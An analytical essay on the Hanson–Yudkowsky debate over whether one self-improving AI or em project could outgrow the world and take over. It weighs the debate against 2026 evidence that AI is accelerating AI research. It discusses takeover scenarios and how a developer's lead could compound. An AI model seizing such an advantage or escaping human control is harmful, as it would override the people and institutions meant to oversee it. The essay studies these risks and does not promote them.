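A one-year lead matters more in an em economy because the economy grows faster, though neither side's argument includes the following calculations. When an economy doubles every fifteen years, a one-year lead equals about 5 percent growth. When it doubles every month, the same lead equals twelve doublings, or growth by a factor of 4,096, and a lead of about two days equals 5 percent growth. Even at the fourteen-month doubling time that present factory methods might allow, a one-year lead equals 81 percent growth.

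Growing by a factor of 4,096 would not necessarily let a project take over the world. A project producing $1 billion a year would need about seventeen monthly doublings to match today's world economy of roughly $110 trillion. A government-backed project that started at $1 trillion would need only seven.

Hanson's argument therefore works only if leads become much shorter in calendar time or leaders depend on trade with everyone else. Speeding up the leader won't by itself shorten leads, since rivals without ems are no faster than before. Dependence on trade is the more convincing answer. A project can improve its software in secret, but it cannot double its output every month without chip factories, power plants and all their suppliers. If it buys from these businesses, they grow as well, and they can sell to its rivals. If it cuts itself off after starting with a million ems, it would still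 have the equivalent of about fifty million engineers after a year, assuming r is 0.5 and there is no crowding, but it would have to run them on the computers it already had.

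## Why does the book doubt that a self-improving AI would take over, and has that held up?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson doubts that a self-improving AI would take over because he thinks intelligence consists of a great many parts, which no small team could improve faster than everyone else combined. AI has since arrived much sooner than he expected, and it has begun to speed up AI research. But it has needed huge amounts of hardware and human knowledge, as he predicted, and no small team has used it to outgrow the rest of the world.

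### A secret discovery and a quick victory

In the scenario Hanson argues against, which Muehlhauser quotes, a small team starts with an AI and few resources by world standards. The team finds a big improvement to the AI's overall design, and the improved AI helps it find several more. Soon the team and its AI are better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, and the AI takes over within days to months.

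Hanson says that anyone who expects a self-improving AI to take over must think that one team could be first to discover a powerful set of design ideas and keep it secret for long enough. He compares this scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. In 2014, responding to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he compared it to a mistake somebody might have made in the year 1000. A person who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging "an industry" and waving it about in the town square until everyone bowed. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

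The book lists fifteen reasons for doubt, each no longer than a sentence. They concern the design of minds, the history of the human brain, and how research works.

### Does design matter less than detail?

Hanson says that high-level architecture has made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that new proposals for it are increasingly rare, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where having many good details matters more than the overall plan. He also thinks that each mental task draws on many separate modules. That would explain why people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, even if there is no general faculty that an AI could improve all at once.

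Much of this goes back to the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collect. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to hand-code common-sense knowledge as a vast number of logical statements. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge, as the designs of most new technologies do, which would make it easier for teams to share their work.

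Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite. He thought about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could share much, so improvements would stay with whoever made them.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison from 2023, searches the debate for predictions that later events could test. Its author sided with Hanson on hardware. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, whose makers used graphics chips to train a far bigger neural network than they otherwise could have, and for the next eight years the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. The author also sided with Hanson on sharing, because most developers had settled on one design, the transformer, and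 improving it would help with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end and that AI was likely to come before ems. Overall, the author thought Hanson had done a little better.

Some commenters disputed the conclusion about sharing. One wrote that two language models can hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output, and another that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. These are fair points about what is inside the models, but locality depends more on whether one team's discoveries can help another team, which they can when most teams use the same design.

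Hanson's claim about modules has held up less well. Single networks trained on text can translate, write programs and answer questions about almost anything. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued, so that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He was claiming victory as much as admitting error, and the comparison found no clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalise so well. Still, Hanson had written in 2014 that there was no one place to improve intelligence, and training a bigger network on more data came close to being such a place. This didn't favour small teams, though, because it took so many chips.

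Most of these reasons wouldn't hold back an em project. It needs no new mental architecture, since an em comes with all the detail of a working mind. Hanson acknowledged in 2014 that a sudden gain was easier to imagine with ems, which would move a lot of intelligence into machines at once instead of creating it. The one reason that would still apply is his claim that software progress follows hardware progress. If that's true, engineers trying to make ems cheaper would get stuck whenever they ran short of computers.

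### Did humans win by brains or by culture?

People who expect an intelligence explosion often point to humans, who overtook every other primate. Hanson replies that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that at first the difference only let humans innovate faster, without directly making them better at anything. In his view, humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture. Sharing culture could involve a threshold, since a species that copies well enough can accumulate innovations instead of losing them. A small difference in brains might have been enough to cross it.

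Hanson also answers those who see human failings as a sign of much room for improvement. He agrees that people are bad at most mental tasks their ancestors didn't need, but he says that many human biases are useful adaptations to a complicated social life, and that very smart AIs would probably have many biases too.

Hanson set out the underlying view in 2008 in "Two Visions of Heritage", which describes humanity's inheritance as content that accumulated steadily in cells, minds and economic habits. In the 2011 debate he said that the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of humans who were given better mental architecture and left in a forest.

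In his main reply, in 2013, Yudkowsky asked how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using the ability it already has to improve its hardware or algorithms. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose that each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work. A mind that does w units of work then gains log(w), or log(w + log(w)) if it reinvests the gain. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, reinvestment raises the gain only from 6.908 to 6.915. Under this assumption, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one.

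Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against such poor returns, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also extended his point about Engelbart to all of history, since farming and science had not let people improve their own brains either.

The evolutionary comparison is weak, and Yudkowsky himself called it "incredibly oversimplified". If culture made each small improvement in the brain more valuable, evolution's steady progress is partly evidence about culture. Yudkowsky's argument about reinvestment is better, because no species in Hanson's history could redesign its own brain. However, it supports only the claim that growth would be fast, not that it would be local.

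Later AI systems have provided evidence for both men's views. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without human content. The language models that followed needed a large share of everything people had written. Google's PaLM 2 paper listed eighteen authors for the data section, more than for architecture.

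More recently, models have gone beyond what people could teach them. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that where AIs can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, they have gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. Human culture seems to have been essential for getting AI started, as Hanson would have expected, but it didn't limit what AI could do.

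Hanson thinks that spreading innovations matters more to growth than making them. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who debated him in 2024, objected afterwards that an innovation could spread inside one large AI in under a millisecond. But any rival with a large AI of its own would have the same advantage.

Hanson's view of primates also somewhat weakens his argument about ems. He allows that tweaks might at most double an em's IQ before returns diminish. In his 2016 review of the book, Peter McCluskey called Hanson's reasons somewhat plausible but predicted that few sceptics would accept them. He suggested that engineers might emulate a bonobo and tweak its intelligence until it surpassed humans, a scenario that requires only small changes to Hanson's assumptions. The more alike human and primate brains are, the less engineers would have to change. Hanson could reply that the bonobo mainly lacks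 the capacity for culture, which humans already have, so a similar tweak to a human em would achieve much less. McCluskey also complained that Hanson doesn't say what to do about a modest chance of a huge disaster.

### Is research short of money or geniuses?

The last four reasons concern research. Hanson says that the world may spend too little on it, but not vastly too little, and that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research. He also says that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence isn't vastly more useful in research than in other work. In 2008 he had guessed that large insights are much rarer than small ones. If he is right, a genius AI would not find enormous gains that everyone else had missed.

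These reasons apply equally to ems. Shulman imagined a project that copies its best engineers, but if progress depends on many small contributions, the best engineers are worth less than he supposed. The project would still gain from having many copies of them.

The same reasoning implies that research is easier to automate. If most research consists of many ordinary steps, AIs don't have to be geniuses to do it. Patel thinks AI research suits them because much of it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

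### Hanson's forecasts since 2014

Hanson has changed his mind very little. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for it to arrive without much warning. After ChatGPT appeared, he still expected the economy's next speedup to come in the next few centuries and take about a decade. He also said the new chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared. In the 2024 debate he again said human-level AI could take a century, judging by how slowly machines were replacing human workers.

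Hanson's dates for the arrival of AI now look far too late. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and it works as an agent on long tasks. But being wrong about when AI will arrive would not make him wrong about whether one project will pull far ahead of the others. He made this distinction himself in 2017, writing that believing in very smart machines, in their early arrival, or in fast growth is not enough reason to expect a local explosion.

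In 2023 Hanson added that the winning team would have to stop others from using its key innovation, and that its AI would need to coordinate itself on an enormous scale. Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. A commenter objected that an AI would have such powers only after it had outgrown all the others, so those powers could not explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good objection, because Hanson was asking how one AI would get so far ahead, and Shapira describes only what it could do afterwards.

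### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By most accounts, AI is already speeding up AI research, though nobody knows whether the effect can sustain itself. The strongest evidence comes from METR, which tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

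AI companies report similar changes in their own work. According to GovAI, Anthropic's AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear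 answers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away.

The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If this means Yudkowsky's k is 0.1 to 0.2, an improvement of 100 units would lead to further improvements totalling only 11 to 25 units. According to Smith's summary, Naam's reasons are that AI can automate only short stretches of research, greater ability brings diminishing returns, further progress takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress shows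 no sign of accelerating.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is evidence against the last of these. The point about cost has held up better. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had become more expensive.

METR's findings changed Tom Davidson's mind more about when AI research will be fully automated than about what will happen afterwards. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks better AI adds far more labour than he used to believe. A twofold speedup also rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, although a shortage could still appear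 later. Davidson wasn't replying to Naam, but if he is right about labour, Naam may have underestimated the loop.

Even when each improvement to an AI greatly helps with the next, each round takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot approach infinity at a fixed date. If each round requires developers to train a new model for weeks or months, years of progress might still fit into months. Yudkowsky's explosion in hours would need an AI that could improve itself without such training.

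### Has one developer pulled away?

None of that evidence shows that one project is leaving the rest behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both report handing substantial research to AI, so at least two companies have the feedback loop that the takeover scenario gives to only one. They also sell access to their models, so others can use them for research. Hanson wrote in 2014 that a project gains little advantage from feedback that works nearly as well outside the project as inside.

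But a developer can use its newest models before anyone else can. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task AI models can handle doubled every four months. A company that held a model back for four months would have a research assistant that could handle tasks twice as long as its customers' models could. With a year's lead, it could handle tasks eight times as long.

Companies also seem to have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Shulman's view that firms can keep technical secrets for at least a while. It is also evidence against Yudkowsky's old view that one AI project's improvements would be of little use to another, because if that were true, companies would have no reason to hide them.

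Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Those developers may have accelerated less than Anthropic, which would be some evidence that the gains are staying local. But the difference could also come from the choice of models and benchmarks, and the estimate measures how much progress has sped up, not which developer is ahead.

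Hanson argued against a scenario in which a tiny project takes over, and that has become less plausible since 2008 because AI needs so much hardware. But today's leading developers are large companies with many chips, and they would need to grow far less to dominate. Most of his fifteen reasons explain why a small team is unlikely to make a brilliant discovery, not why a large one would fail to turn a lead of several months into a permanent advantage.
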